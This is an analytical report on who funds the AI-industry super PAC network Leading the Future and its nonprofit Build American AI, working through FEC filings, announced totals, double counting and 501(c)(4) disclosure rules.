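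Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. If that is accurate, lawmakers give the super PAC's requests extra weight because of OpenAI's name, whether or not the company agrees with them or Brockman gives any instructions.

Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that works on corporate political spending, told Inc. that donations by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company", and that boards should consider the effect on the company's reputation when those donations overlap with its business interests. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, added that the distinction is especially hard to maintain when the donor still runs the company.

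The two sides are partly answering different questions. FEC records support the claim that Brockman gave in a "personal capacity", in the sense that the money was his own. But that is weak evidence that OpenAI had no influence, because he still held his position there when he made the gift, and a second senior executive had helped to set up the organisation that received it.

### Palantir and Joe Lonsdale

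The case for calling Palantir a funder is much weaker. It rests mainly on Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company that works for defense and intelligence agencies. Lonsdale left its management long ago and now runs the venture capital firm 8VC. Brockman, by contrast, was OpenAI's president when he donated.

Reports about the network often conflate Lonsdale with Palantir. CNN's Wright described the network's founders, including Lonsdale, as "tech giants". Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026) quotes the academic Hamid Ekbia on the election activities of "big tech companies such as Palantir and OpenAI". The Tech Oversight Project went furthest, naming Palantir in its headline as a funder of the network.

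Leading the Future's filing for 2025 lists no gift from Palantir or Lonsdale. Asked about Lonsdale, Vlasto told City & State (2026) that he had given to American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC. By that account, Lonsdale's personal money did not go to Leading the Future, which says it funds Build American AI. The filing cannot rule out a direct gift to the nonprofit from either Palantir or Lonsdale. The nonprofit's own director has given an assurance about OpenAI, but there is no similar assurance about Palantir.

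The question about Palantir came up because Think Big ran an ad tying Bores, who once worked there, to the company's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. Bores's campaign replied that his work at Palantir had nothing to do with the ICE contract and that he had left the company over it. The attack was odd for a network with a Palantir co-founder among its backers, and it would be odder still if Palantir itself were paying for the network, since the ad encouraged voters to think badly of the company.

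### The staff revolt and the donors' retreat

OpenAI's employees tested the "personal capacity" defence more than any outside critic did. In May 2026 they challenged Lehane at a tense meeting and asked the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, one employee told Transformer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of the public statement on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article about internal Slack messages.

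Some of them welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, who works on making AI systems behave as intended, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. Jain's remark supports Kasten's account, because the statement would have been useful in Congress only if people there thought the super PAC spoke for OpenAI.

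Around 11 June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times made this public on 30 September. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they never gave the second $25 million. In July, Fearn was still describing the Brockmans' gifts as half of a $50 million commitment.

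According to Semafor's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down, and his apology to staff supports that. The timing leaves some doubt, though, because the payment was already overdue by the May meeting. As Stan notes, the super PAC had told the Times in February that the money would arrive in the first quarter. Brockman may have been hesitating for other reasons, or staff may have complained earlier than the published accounts suggest. His wording also doesn't rule out a later gift.

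Meanwhile, some OpenAI employees had begun funding Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules for the leading AI companies and was created partly to counter Leading the Future. In July, Fearn reported that seven current employees had given it more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each.

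Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Bores, and smaller sums to three candidates, for a total of at least $428,000. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, thought the gifts also reflected well on OpenAI, because its employees evidently felt free to oppose their leaders.

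Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, had raised about $742,000 by the end of June. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million, roughly a hundred times as much. One engineer gave more than 90% of the money from employee gifts with published amounts, so the totals are a poor measure of how widely staff shared his view. The gifts mattered more as a signal, because AI researchers are scarce and a company that wants to keep them has to care what they think of its president's politics.

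Ron Conway, a venture investor and major Democratic donor, was the next backer to turn away. He had been among the super PAC's early supporters. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 Politico quoted Jay Carney as saying Conway regretted ever giving the super PAC money. Carney, a former press secretary in the Obama White House, now heads policy and communications at Conway's firm, SV Angel, according to *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* (Clarke, 2026). Because Carney's job is to speak for the firm, his statement is good evidence of what Conway wanted people to hear, but perhaps not of everything he thought.

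Hashim and Irwin argue that the network courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves, as Fairshake had before it. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, but it and its affiliated super PACs still had more than $20 million. Brockman had changed his mind and Conway had regrets, but that did not undo the donations they had already made.

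## What is the $140 million, and who gave it?

The $140 million is a fundraising total that Leading the Future announced in April 2026 for itself and its affiliated groups. The figure is unaudited and is not a budget. It covers a nonprofit that files no donor reports with the FEC, and it almost certainly includes money that donors had promised but not paid. FEC reports show $75.85 million from outside donors, nearly all of it from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg and Anna Brockman.

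### The three announcements

The total grew in three steps. The table compares each announcement with the donations the network's federal super PACs had reported by then, excluding transfers among themselves.

| Announced | Total claimed | Donations on the FEC record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | More than $100 million | $25.1 million | About $75 million |
| 30 January 2026 | $125 million | $50.85 million | About $74 million |
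| Mid-April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.85 million | About $64 million |

The money first announced had been committed, but only a quarter of it had arrived. News reports did not always distinguish commitments from money received. Fortune (2025), for example, described a "new $100 million super PAC network".

In January the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and to have $70 million in cash, including its nonprofit groups (NOTUS, 2026). The super PACs' FEC reports, filed the same day, showed much less. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the amount raised at $50.8 million. Part of the difference is that the $125 million included the $100 million announced earlier, according to an Axios article from that day, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI, a16z cash flows to AI super PAC*. The network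 was therefore counting its launch commitments as money raised.

The April figure shows the same practice. Benzinga, citing CNBC, reported that Leading the Future said it had raised $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, bringing the total to $140 million. But the super PAC alone received $25 million that quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, as Axios reported from the FEC filing. Both figures can be right only if the network had already counted at least $10 million of that gift in January. It had probably counted all $25 million as a commitment. In that case, the additional $15 million was either new promises or money from donors who don't appear in the super PACs' reports.

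A large total is useful to a group like this even before the money arrives. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules. A candidate deciding whether to support an AI bill has to consider what the network might spend, and an announced $140 million is more frightening than the $51 million Leading the Future had in the bank at the end of March.

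### The donors on the public record

Seven entries account for all the outside donations. The entries come from Leading the Future's report for 2025, the dated gifts on Citation Needed's page and the affiliates' filings as described by NOTUS.

| Donor | Recipient | Date | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through A16Z Capital Management | Leading the Future | 22 August 2025 | $25,000,000 | 33.0% |
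| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | 11 February 2026 | $25,000,000 | 33.0% |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | 12 September 2025 | $12,500,000 | 16.5% |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | 12 September 2025 | $12,500,000 | 16.5% |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | 21 October 2025 | $500,000 | 0.66% |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | By 31 December 2025 | $250,000 | 0.33% |
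| Perplexity | Leading the Future | 22 August 2025 | $100,000 | 0.13% |
| **Total** | | | **$75,850,000** | |

Andreessen and Horowitz supplied about two thirds of the money and the Brockmans about one third. All other donors together gave $850,000, or 1.1% of the total. The network's announcements named Conway, Lonsdale and Perplexity alongside the main donors, which made its support look broader than it was.

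The filings also confirm Vlasto's account of where Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder, sent his money. His company gave $250,000, about a third of one percent of the recorded total, and the Brockmans gave 100 times as much. Summaries of the network's funding often leave out this difference. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) refers to more than $125 million from a handful of very wealthy AI investors, "including the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir". It treats the announced total as money already received and gives the two donors equal prominence.

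These percentages apply only to the super PACs. A donor who gave the super PACs little may have given the nonprofit a lot, and the FEC record would not show it.

The record also shows who gave the money more clearly than where it went. The Campaign Legal Center document announces an FEC complaint, filed on 5 May 2026, alleging that American Mission and Think Big paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide their spending. The Intercept later found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The complaint concerns the super PACs' suppliers and does not dispute the list of donors.

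### How the same money can count twice

Anyone who adds up the FEC entries can easily get a total that is far too high, for two reasons.

The reports list gifts from certain companies twice, first under the company and then under the people whose money it was. Leading the Future's 2025 report lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management with the note "see attribution below", then $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, marked "partnership attribution". Adding every donor line in the report counts that $25 million twice and gives $75.1 million, while the report's own total for contributions is $50.1 million.

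This probably explains a figure published the day before the election. Koltai, citing FEC filings, wrote that the network had received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Counting the same $50 million twice, once for the firm and once for its founders, and adding $25 million for the Brockmans gives exactly $125 million. The correct sum is $75 million. Because the network had announced $125 million in January, the mistaken figure makes it look as though FEC filings had confirmed the announcement.

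Transfers inside the network are the other reason. When Leading the Future sends money to Think Big, both committees report it, one as spending and the other as income. The official totals for 2025, published by the FEC (2026), show how to correct for this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future's receipts | $50,310,579 |
| Think Big's receipts | $5,500,000 |
| American Mission's receipts | $5,250,000 |
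| Sum of the three | $61,060,579 |
| Less $5 million sent by Leading the Future to each affiliate | −$10,000,000 |
| Less bank interest | −$210,579 |
| **Donations from outside the network** | **$50,850,000** |

The result matches Bloomberg's $50.8 million. Adding the $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave in February 2026 brings it to $75.85 million.

Citation Needed's tracker gives a higher total of $80.8 million, made up of $75.1 million for Leading the Future, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. The Think Big figure includes the first $5 million from Leading the Future, which the tracker has already counted once. American Mission received an identical transfer on the same day, 15 December 2025, but the tracker omits it and counts only Lonsdale's gift. An earlier version of the page showed $75.8 million, exactly $5 million less. The difference is therefore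 very likely a double count and not a new donor.

The potential double-counting has grown as Leading the Future has transferred more money to the other two committees. By 14 October 2026, Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future, and its only other contribution was Conway's $500,000, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Koltai found that American Mission had received $20 million from Leading the Future. Adding up the three committees' contributions without removing these transfers would now give about $120 million, which is about $44.5 million too much.

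### What the other $64 million could be

Subtracting $75.85 million from $140 million leaves about $64 million that doesn't appear as a donation to any of the federal super PACs. It could include unpaid commitments, gifts to the nonprofit and gifts to committees that report to state authorities instead of the FEC.

The largest identifiable part of the unexplained amount is probably the second $25 million, which the Brockmans never paid. The network still had reason to count it in April, since Greg Brockman did not tell OpenAI's staff until June that he had changed his mind. Without it, about $39 million is unexplained.

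The January figures offer a test of this explanation. The network then claimed to have raised $125 million and to hold $70 million in cash, so it had either spent the other $55 million or not yet received it. According to the FEC's figures, the three super PACs spent only about $920,000 in 2025, excluding transfers to other groups in the network. If all $125 million had arrived, the nonprofits and state committees would have had to spend around $54 million in just over four months. Build American AI's announced advertising plans came to much less than that.

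Unpaid commitments are a much better explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million was still two weeks away, and the Brockmans' second $25 million was due that quarter. If the network counted both in full, they would explain $50 million of the $55 million. Counting full commitments would also explain the $100 million announced at the launch, as $50 million from each pair of donors.

Under the same assumption, the rest of the network had actually received about $24 million, which is what remains of the $125 million after subtracting the $50.85 million on record and the $50 million in promises. Separate cash figures are consistent with this estimate. The three super PACs had $49.6 million in the bank at the end of 2025, so about $20 million of the claimed $70 million was in other accounts. This suggests that the rest of the network had not spent most of the money it received. Both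 estimates depend on the network's own rounded totals, so an error of a few million dollars would be easy to miss.

By April the corresponding amount was about $39 million. Most of it probably went to Build American AI, which claimed about $50 million in cash that August. Some of it may have been promises from other donors.

State committees likely explain a smaller part of the difference. The $75.85 million already includes the $3 million that Leading the Future sent to American Mission Florida, so only gifts that the Florida committee received from elsewhere would help explain the gap.

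Another possibility is that the network counted some of its own transfers twice. By the end of March, Leading the Future had sent at least $23 million to affiliated groups. If the announced total added up what each group had received, part of the $64 million would be money already in the table of donors. The reported announcements gave one total for all the groups, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. The January figures make it less likely, though, because commitments and cash explain nearly everything without double counting.

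### Donations since April

The FEC record of outside donations has hardly changed since the $140 million announcement. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Leading the Future had taken in $75.54 million by 31 March 2026, of which $75.1 million was donations. The rest is probably bank interest. The last recorded outside gift to any of the three original super PACs is still the one from Andreessen and Horowitz on 11 February.

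The network didn't urgently need more money. Axios reported that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June. Shortly before the election, the network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis.

The next reports were due on 3 December and cover 15 October to 23 November. The $75.85 million doesn't include any donations made in those weeks, since the figures for Think Big, for example, stop on 14 October.

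Those reports matter most for Building the Future. It had raised nothing by 30 September, according to Transformer, but later spent $2.51 million supporting Graham. The money could have come from Leading the Future, new donors or Build American AI. If it came from Build American AI, a nonprofit, the FEC report would list the group as the donor but might not identify the people who funded the gift.

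## Who paid for Build American AI?

Most of Build American AI's money seems to have come from donors who don't appear in any public record. FEC filings show one payment to the nonprofit, $500,000 from Leading the Future in October 2025. Ten months later, Build American AI said it had about $50 million in the bank. The network's super PACs could have supplied only a small part of that.

### The $500,000 donation

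The payment is the last entry in Leading the Future's FEC report for 2025. The super PAC made it on 9 October, in the month Build American AI launched, so it was probably start-up money. It equalled 1% of what Leading the Future had raised by then, and at most 5% of what the nonprofit reportedly planned to spend on advertising by the spring.

The filing shows that Leading the Future did not give Build American AI $5 million. It lists two payments of $5 million and one of $500,000. Three payments of $5 million would have exceeded the total spending it reports, $11.04 million. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave "$5 million each" to Think Big and American Mission "and the advocacy arm Build American AI", which could be read to mean that the nonprofit also received $5 million.

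All of Leading the Future's donations for the year had arrived by 9 October, so the $500,000 originally came from Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans, Perplexity or some mix of them. Nathan Leamer's remark that Leading the Future "funds my crew" is accurate, but $500,000 would not have funded the crew's announced plans for long.

### How much more could the super PACs have sent?

Leading the Future itemises its spending, so its payments up to 31 March 2026 can be added up exactly. The table combines the 2025 report with Leading the Future's report for the first quarter of 2026.

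| Leading the Future's spending, $ million | August–December 2025 | January–March 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big and American Mission | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| American Mission Florida | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Its own running costs | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Build American AI | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **11.04** | **13.35** | **24.39** |

Nothing is left over. When the first influencer posts appeared in early April, the super PAC had given the nonprofit $500,000 and no more.

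Leading the Future's second-quarter balances leave almost no room for another payment. It began April with $51.14 million and sent $20 million to its two affiliates, which should have left $31.14 million. It ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios. The extra $0.36 million is slightly more than bank interest would explain, so it may also include a refund or some other small receipt. A payment of several million dollars to the nonprofit would have made the June balance noticeably lower.

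The affiliates could have paid the nonprofit themselves, but they paid it little, if anything, in 2025. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026) shows that Think Big spent $118,353 that year, all but $3 of it on independent expenditures. American Mission spent about $260,000 in total.

The position is less clear from July onwards. Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the start of July, and Think Big's receipts show that it got another $4.5 million of this by 14 October. The public totals don't show where all of the rest went, but they set an upper limit for the three original super PACs together. Two of the figures come from press counts. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that the affiliates had spent more than $28 million on election ads by early September. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept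 found that the network reported $34 million in cash in October.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| All outside donations to the super PACs, plus about $1 million in estimated bank interest | $76.9 million |
| Less cash still held in October 2026 | −$34.0 million |
| Less independent expenditures by early September | −$28.0 million |
| Less the payment to American Mission Florida | −$3.0 million |
| Less Leading the Future's running costs to 31 March | −$0.9 million |
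| **Most that could have gone to anything else** | **$11.0 million** |

This $11 million includes the recorded $500,000. The nonprofit probably got far less than the maximum, because the same money also had to cover six more weeks of election ads, Leading the Future's costs after March and the affiliates' overheads.

The most obvious gap is in Think Big's spending. Transformer's tracker shows that it had spent $23.09 million by 14 October, but its independent expenditures had reached only $18.79 million by 1 December. At least $4.3 million therefore went elsewhere, possibly to consultants, polling, state-level groups or Build American AI. Think Big's itemised reports would show where, since a super PAC has to list its payments as well as its donors.

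### The money outside the super PACs

The network's statements suggest that a lot of money was reaching it by another route. In January 2026 it claimed to have $70 million in cash. Going by Bloomberg Law's total for the super PACs, about $20 million of that was in accounts that don't report to the FEC.

Build American AI is the most likely to hold most of that money. American Mission Florida may have had some of it, but Leading the Future first paid the Florida committee in March, so any money the committee held in January came from another source. Transformer lists one more federal super PAC in the network, Race for the Future, but it had raised nothing by the end of March. Even if the nonprofit still had all of the $500,000 donation, that would account for only 2.5% of the $20 million.

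Build American AI gave Axios its $50 million figure on 31 August 2026. The super PACs contributed at most $11 million of that, so at least $39 million, or 78%, came from other sources. If the super PACs gave only the recorded $500,000, other sources account for 99%.

If the claim is true, the group had taken in more than $50 million, because cash on hand excludes money already spent. By then it had paid for sign-up ads and influencers and had announced a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. If it had already spent all of that $10 million, its total income was more than $60 million.

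If the January and August claims are both right, the nonprofit's cash grew by at least $30 million in eight months. Over most of that period, the super PACs recorded no outside gifts. Donors may have come to prefer the nonprofit because it didn't have to name them, particularly after Brockman's gifts caused trouble at OpenAI. Or the nonprofit may have been collecting on promises made much earlier.

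### How strong is this conclusion?

The case for large unrecorded donations depends on a few assumptions, most importantly that the network's figures are true. Nobody outside the network has audited the $70 million or $50 million figures. The network benefits from appearing well funded, and it had already counted unpaid commitments as money "raised".

Both claims referred to cash, which should exclude commitments. If the nonprofit counted commitments, it had not yet received some of the $50 million and might never receive it. Even publicised commitments can fall through, as the Brockmans' second $25 million did.

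The $50 million might also have been the total for the whole network, which the nonprofit or Axios attributed to the nonprofit alone. The super PACs reported $34 million in October after a quarter with no new donations to Leading the Future, so they probably held at least that much at the end of August. Build American AI's share would then have been at most about $16 million. That would considerably weaken the case for large unrecorded gifts, though the $20 million from January would still need explaining. However, both Axios and Moore attributed the money to the nonprofit without qualification.

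A nonprofit's cash can also come from loans rather than donations. There is no sign that Build American AI borrowed money, and few lenders would want to lend tens of millions of dollars to a year-old advocacy group.

Build American AI must have had money besides Leading the Future's donation by the spring of 2026, even if the $50 million was wildly exaggerated. The evidence for this does not depend on the network's claims. Transformer estimated that the nonprofit's sign-up ads had cost at least $500,000 by early March, which alone would have used up the donation. The nonprofit also had to pay for an executive director, a website, lobbying work and, soon afterwards, influencers.

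So Build American AI almost certainly had sources of income other than the recorded payment, and most of its money probably came from them. The number of donors and their identities are unknown.

The undisclosed donors could have been existing donors to the network. Andreessen, Horowitz or their firm could also have given money directly to the nonprofit without it appearing in any FEC report. OpenAI has denied that the company or the Brockmans did so. The summary of Moore's article describes Build American AI as "backed by" Andreessen and OpenAI's president. That description is fair if it refers to their gifts to Leading the Future, but the recorded money behind the nonprofit amounts to $500,000.

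Other companies had reasons to give, since technology firms were planning data centers in the states where the nonprofit began its August campaign. Moore reported that OpenAI planned a $15 billion site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and that Amazon, Google and Meta had projects in Ohio. Leamer also had business connections outside AI, since a construction trade group paid his consulting firm more than $150,000 in 2024. But having a motive doesn't show that a company gave, and the data center industry already had its own way of paying for such campaigns. Its main trade association, the Data Center Coalition, has set up advocacy groups in eight states, and their ads in five of those states have drawn nearly 54 million views on YouTube.

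### Why nobody can trace a donation to a video

Even a complete list of donors might not show who paid the influencers. Once donations are mixed in one bank account, attributing a payment to particular donors depends on the choice of accounting rule.

Leading the Future's $500,000 donation is a small example of the problem, because the bank records would look the same whichever donors' money it came from. If the super PAC spent its oldest money first, the donation came from Andreessen, Horowitz and possibly Perplexity, whose gifts arrived on 22 August 2025. If it spent its newest money first, the donation came entirely from the Brockmans, whose gifts arrived on 12 September. If every donor paid in proportion, the two Andreessen Horowitz founders together gave $249,501, the Brockmans gave the same amount, and Perplexity gave $998.

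At the reported price, the recorded $500,000 would have paid for up to 100 TikTok videos, which could well have covered the entire campaign. The recorded donors could therefore have paid the influencers' fees, even though they account for a tiny part of the nonprofit's apparent income.

But the $500,000 could also have paid for the sign-up ads, though it could not have fully covered both the ads and the influencers. Suppose an undisclosed donor paid for the ads and Leading the Future paid for the influencers. If they had swapped, nobody would have done or seen anything different. Each gift left more money for the other activity, so there is little point in asking which donor's dollars reached a creator such as Megan Linke.

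As a rough estimate, if Build American AI held the whole $20 million in January and paid for everything from one account, Leading the Future's proportional share of a $5,000 video was about $125. Roughly $62 of that would trace back to the Brockmans and $62 to Andreessen and Horowitz. The other $4,875 would have come from sources that are not public.

A donor can avoid this problem by giving money for a stated purpose. If someone had offered Build American AI a grant specifically for influencers, a letter or contract would connect that donor to the campaign. Leamer's text about the "four separate entities" funding him "for this project" could describe such an arrangement, but "this project" might equally mean the whole organisation. Leading the Future recorded the purpose of its own gift only as "donation".

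Pooling affects responsibility differently. A donor who gave general support to Build American AI can truthfully say that they never paid an influencer, because nobody can show that they did. But they helped fund an organisation that did, and it would have had less to spend without them. Their responsibility for the campaign depends mostly on what they knew about the group's methods, which bank records cannot show.

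### Who paid for Building the Future?

Build American AI may also have put money into elections. The nonprofit launched the super PAC Building the Future on the day it announced its $50 million. The super PAC had no money on 30 September, according to Transformer's tracker, but by mid-October it had spent about $400,000 supporting Darline Graham. It eventually spent $2.51 million on her, almost half of the network's total spending on her.

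Its donor was still not public in early December. Hashim and Irwin reasoned that the group must have raised money after that date. This is very likely, though a committee can also buy on credit and report a debt. Its first report to cover most of the spending was due on 3 December, a month after South Carolina had voted, so voters had no way of learning before the election who had paid. Citation Needed's page still showed no receipts a few days after that deadline.

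Leading the Future is one of two obvious candidates for who funded Build American AI. It had funded the network's other super PACs and still had plenty of money, so a transfer from it would follow the usual pattern. In that case, the original donors are already known.

The other possible funder is the nonprofit Build American AI, which created the group, shared its focus on data centers and claimed to have $50 million. A payment from Build American AI seems at least as likely as one from Leading the Future, but no published record supports either. The money could also have come from a new donor, such as a company planning a data center.

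If Build American AI paid, the FEC report would list the date and amount of each gift. It would be the first official record of the nonprofit's money going into an election, and it would show that the group could afford a seven-figure gift. It would also give some support to the $50 million claim, though a $2.51 million payment is only 5% of that sum.

The nonprofit's name would not reveal whose money it was. The same is true of Jobs and Democracy PAC's funding on the other side of the AI debate. The super PAC, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic is publicly known to have given Public First Action $20 million, but the nonprofit did not have to report the donation. Axios described Anthropic as the nonprofit's only disclosed donor at a time when the group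 said it had more than $50 million in cash.

Build American AI has not voluntarily disclosed any donors. If it paid for all of Building the Future's ads, the $500,000 from Leading the Future could have covered at most a fifth of the cost, and only if the nonprofit had left it unspent for a year. The remaining $2 million would have come either from a later transfer by one of the super PACs or from donors whose names South Carolina's voters may never learn.

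## What may a 501(c)(4) keep secret, and what must it publish?

A 501(c)(4) may withhold its donors' names from the public and, since 2020, from the IRS. It must publish an annual return listing its income, directors and best-paid contractors. The return covering Build American AI's influencer campaign could arrive as late as November 2027, and it might not name the agency SM4.

### The conditions for tax exemption

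The tax code exempts groups "operated exclusively for the promotion of social welfare", but under a long-standing Treasury regulation, "exclusively" means "primarily". Election work does not count as social welfare, but the IRS (the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency) says a group may do some as long as it is not the group's primary activity. Groups may lobby without limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

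No statute or regulation sets the share of a group's work that makes an activity "primary". The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that it is also unclear how to measure campaign activity. Many lawyers advise clients to keep such activity below half of their spending. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the IRS from writing a clearer rule.

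Build American AI is probably well below the limit. Even if it had paid for all of Building the Future's election ads, it would have spent only about 5% of the $50 million it claimed to have. A group can also risk its 501(c)(4) status by mainly serving private partisan interests, but that would be hard to show for a network that supports candidates in both parties.

### The 2020 rule on donors' names

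Until a few years ago, a 501(c)(4) had to give the IRS the names and addresses of its larger donors. The IRS removed the names before releasing the return to the public.

The Trump administration dropped the requirement to report donors' names to the IRS in 2018 through an informal procedure. Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, won a court challenge in 2019 because the IRS had not first asked for public comment, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The IRS then asked for comment and made the same change by regulation, in *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020). Only charities and political organisations now have to report names. Other groups list only the amounts, so the IRS receives the same information the public can see, according to CohnReznick's *IRS finalizes rules easing donor reporting requirements for certain exempt organizations*.

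The IRS said the change would have "no effect on transparency", which is true for the public. But the IRS itself now receives less information, and would have to ask a group such as Build American AI for its donors' names. The regulation still requires every exempt organisation to keep a record of its substantial contributors, so an auditor or a court could obtain the list.

### What Form 990 would show

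Form 990 is the annual return. Very small groups are exempt, and slightly larger ones can file a short version, but the $500,000 Build American AI received from Leading the Future was enough on its own to require the full form.

| Part of the return | What it must show | What it could reveal about Build American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parts I and VIII | Total revenue and its main sources | How much it raised beyond the recorded $500,000 |
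| Part VII, Section A | Officers, directors and key employees, with their pay | Who sits on its board, and what Barclay and Leamer earn |
| Part VII, Section B | The five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000 | Its main consultants, possibly including SM4 |
| Part IX | Spending by type, including advertising | The size of its advertising budget |
| Part X | Cash, debts and other balances at year-end | Whether it held anything like the sums it claimed |
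| Schedule B | Each gift of $5,000 or more, without the donor's name | How many large donors it had |
| Schedule C | Election spending and payments to political committees | Any money it gave to Building the Future |
| Schedule I | Grants of more than $5,000 to other organisations | Other groups it supports |
| Schedule R | Organisations under common control | Whether it regards Leading the Future as related |

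Part III also asks for a description of the group's mission and work, but the answers can be very general. The American Institute for Economic Research (2026), a free-market research group, wrote in its return that it educates people on "the value of personal freedom", among other things. Build American AI could describe the influencer campaign as public education about AI without mentioning creators.

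The figures would be more useful. Part X would show whether the nonprofit had roughly $20 million in cash at the end of 2025, as the network's claims imply, and whether any of the money was borrowed.

Schedule B could help test Leamer's remark about "four separate entities". If the schedule listed four large gifts, one for $500,000, the remark would seem to describe the nonprofit's own donors accurately. If it listed only the $500,000 gift and one other, he was probably thinking of the people who funded the super PAC.

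A recent return from another group shows how much the public can learn from the schedule. Securing American Greatness, a nonprofit linked to President Trump's political team, raised more than $250 million in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump team raised over US$250 million in his first year* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Its three largest gifts were for $60 million, $29 million and $11 million, a total of $100 million from three donors who are still unknown.

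Build American AI must list related organizations on Schedule R of its tax return, which could help show who controls it. Two nonprofits are related if one can appoint or remove most of the other's directors, or if the same people control both. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, so whether it lists Leading the Future would be stronger evidence about their relationship than a spokesperson's statement.

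### Would SM4 have to appear?

Build American AI would have to name SM4 only if the agency was among its five highest-paid contractors and received more than $100,000 in a calendar year. At $5,000 a video, payments for 20 videos would reach $100,000 before any fee for the agency's own work.

The second condition is harder to meet. The nonprofit's preemption campaign included television and digital ads, and firms that place such ads usually handle far more than $100,000. Five such firms would be enough to push SM4 off the list. SM4 would also be missing if Build American AI hired it through a consulting firm, because the return would then name only that firm. Individual creators would almost certainly not appear.

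### When the return was due

A group must file its return by the 15th day of the fifth month after its tax year ends, and it can get six more months just by applying. If Build American AI uses the calendar year, as most organisations do, its first return covers the last months of 2025 and was due on 15 May 2026. With the extension, it was due on 16 November, because the 15th was a Sunday.

By early December 2026, no return for Build American AI seemed to have surfaced. The group may still have filed one, because the IRS takes time to release returns, and ProPublica, which runs the best-known free database of them, gets its copies from the IRS. The New York Times published its article about Trump's nonprofit on 7 December, three weeks after the extended deadline. A nonprofit must also give a copy of its return to anyone who asks, so a reporter could request one directly from Build American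 AI.

The group may have chosen a different tax year. If its first year ended in June 2026, the extended deadline would be in May 2027.

Even if filed promptly, the group's 2025 return would probably not cover the influencers, whose first known posts appeared in April 2026. Payments made that spring belong in the 2026 return, which with an extension is due on 15 November 2027, about 19 months after those posts. That return would also provide the first check on the group's claim of $50 million in August 2026.

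### When a nonprofit must name donors to the FEC

Election law requires disclosure much sooner than tax law does, but it covers far less. A nonprofit that spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures must report them to the FEC. It must report larger sums within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election.

A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files its annual return, but any election ads it buys directly leave a record. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* used this rule to look into Innovation Council, another 501(c)(4) in the AI debate. Citation Needed lists no independent expenditures by Build American AI.

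The reports must also name some donors, and the court case *CREW v. FEC* changed which ones. Under a 1980 FEC regulation, a nonprofit had to name only people who gave money to further the specific expenditure it was reporting. Donors almost never specify an ad, so most groups named nobody. Crossroads GPS, a conservative nonprofit, spent millions of dollars on Ohio's 2012 Senate race without naming donors, and the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued the FEC.

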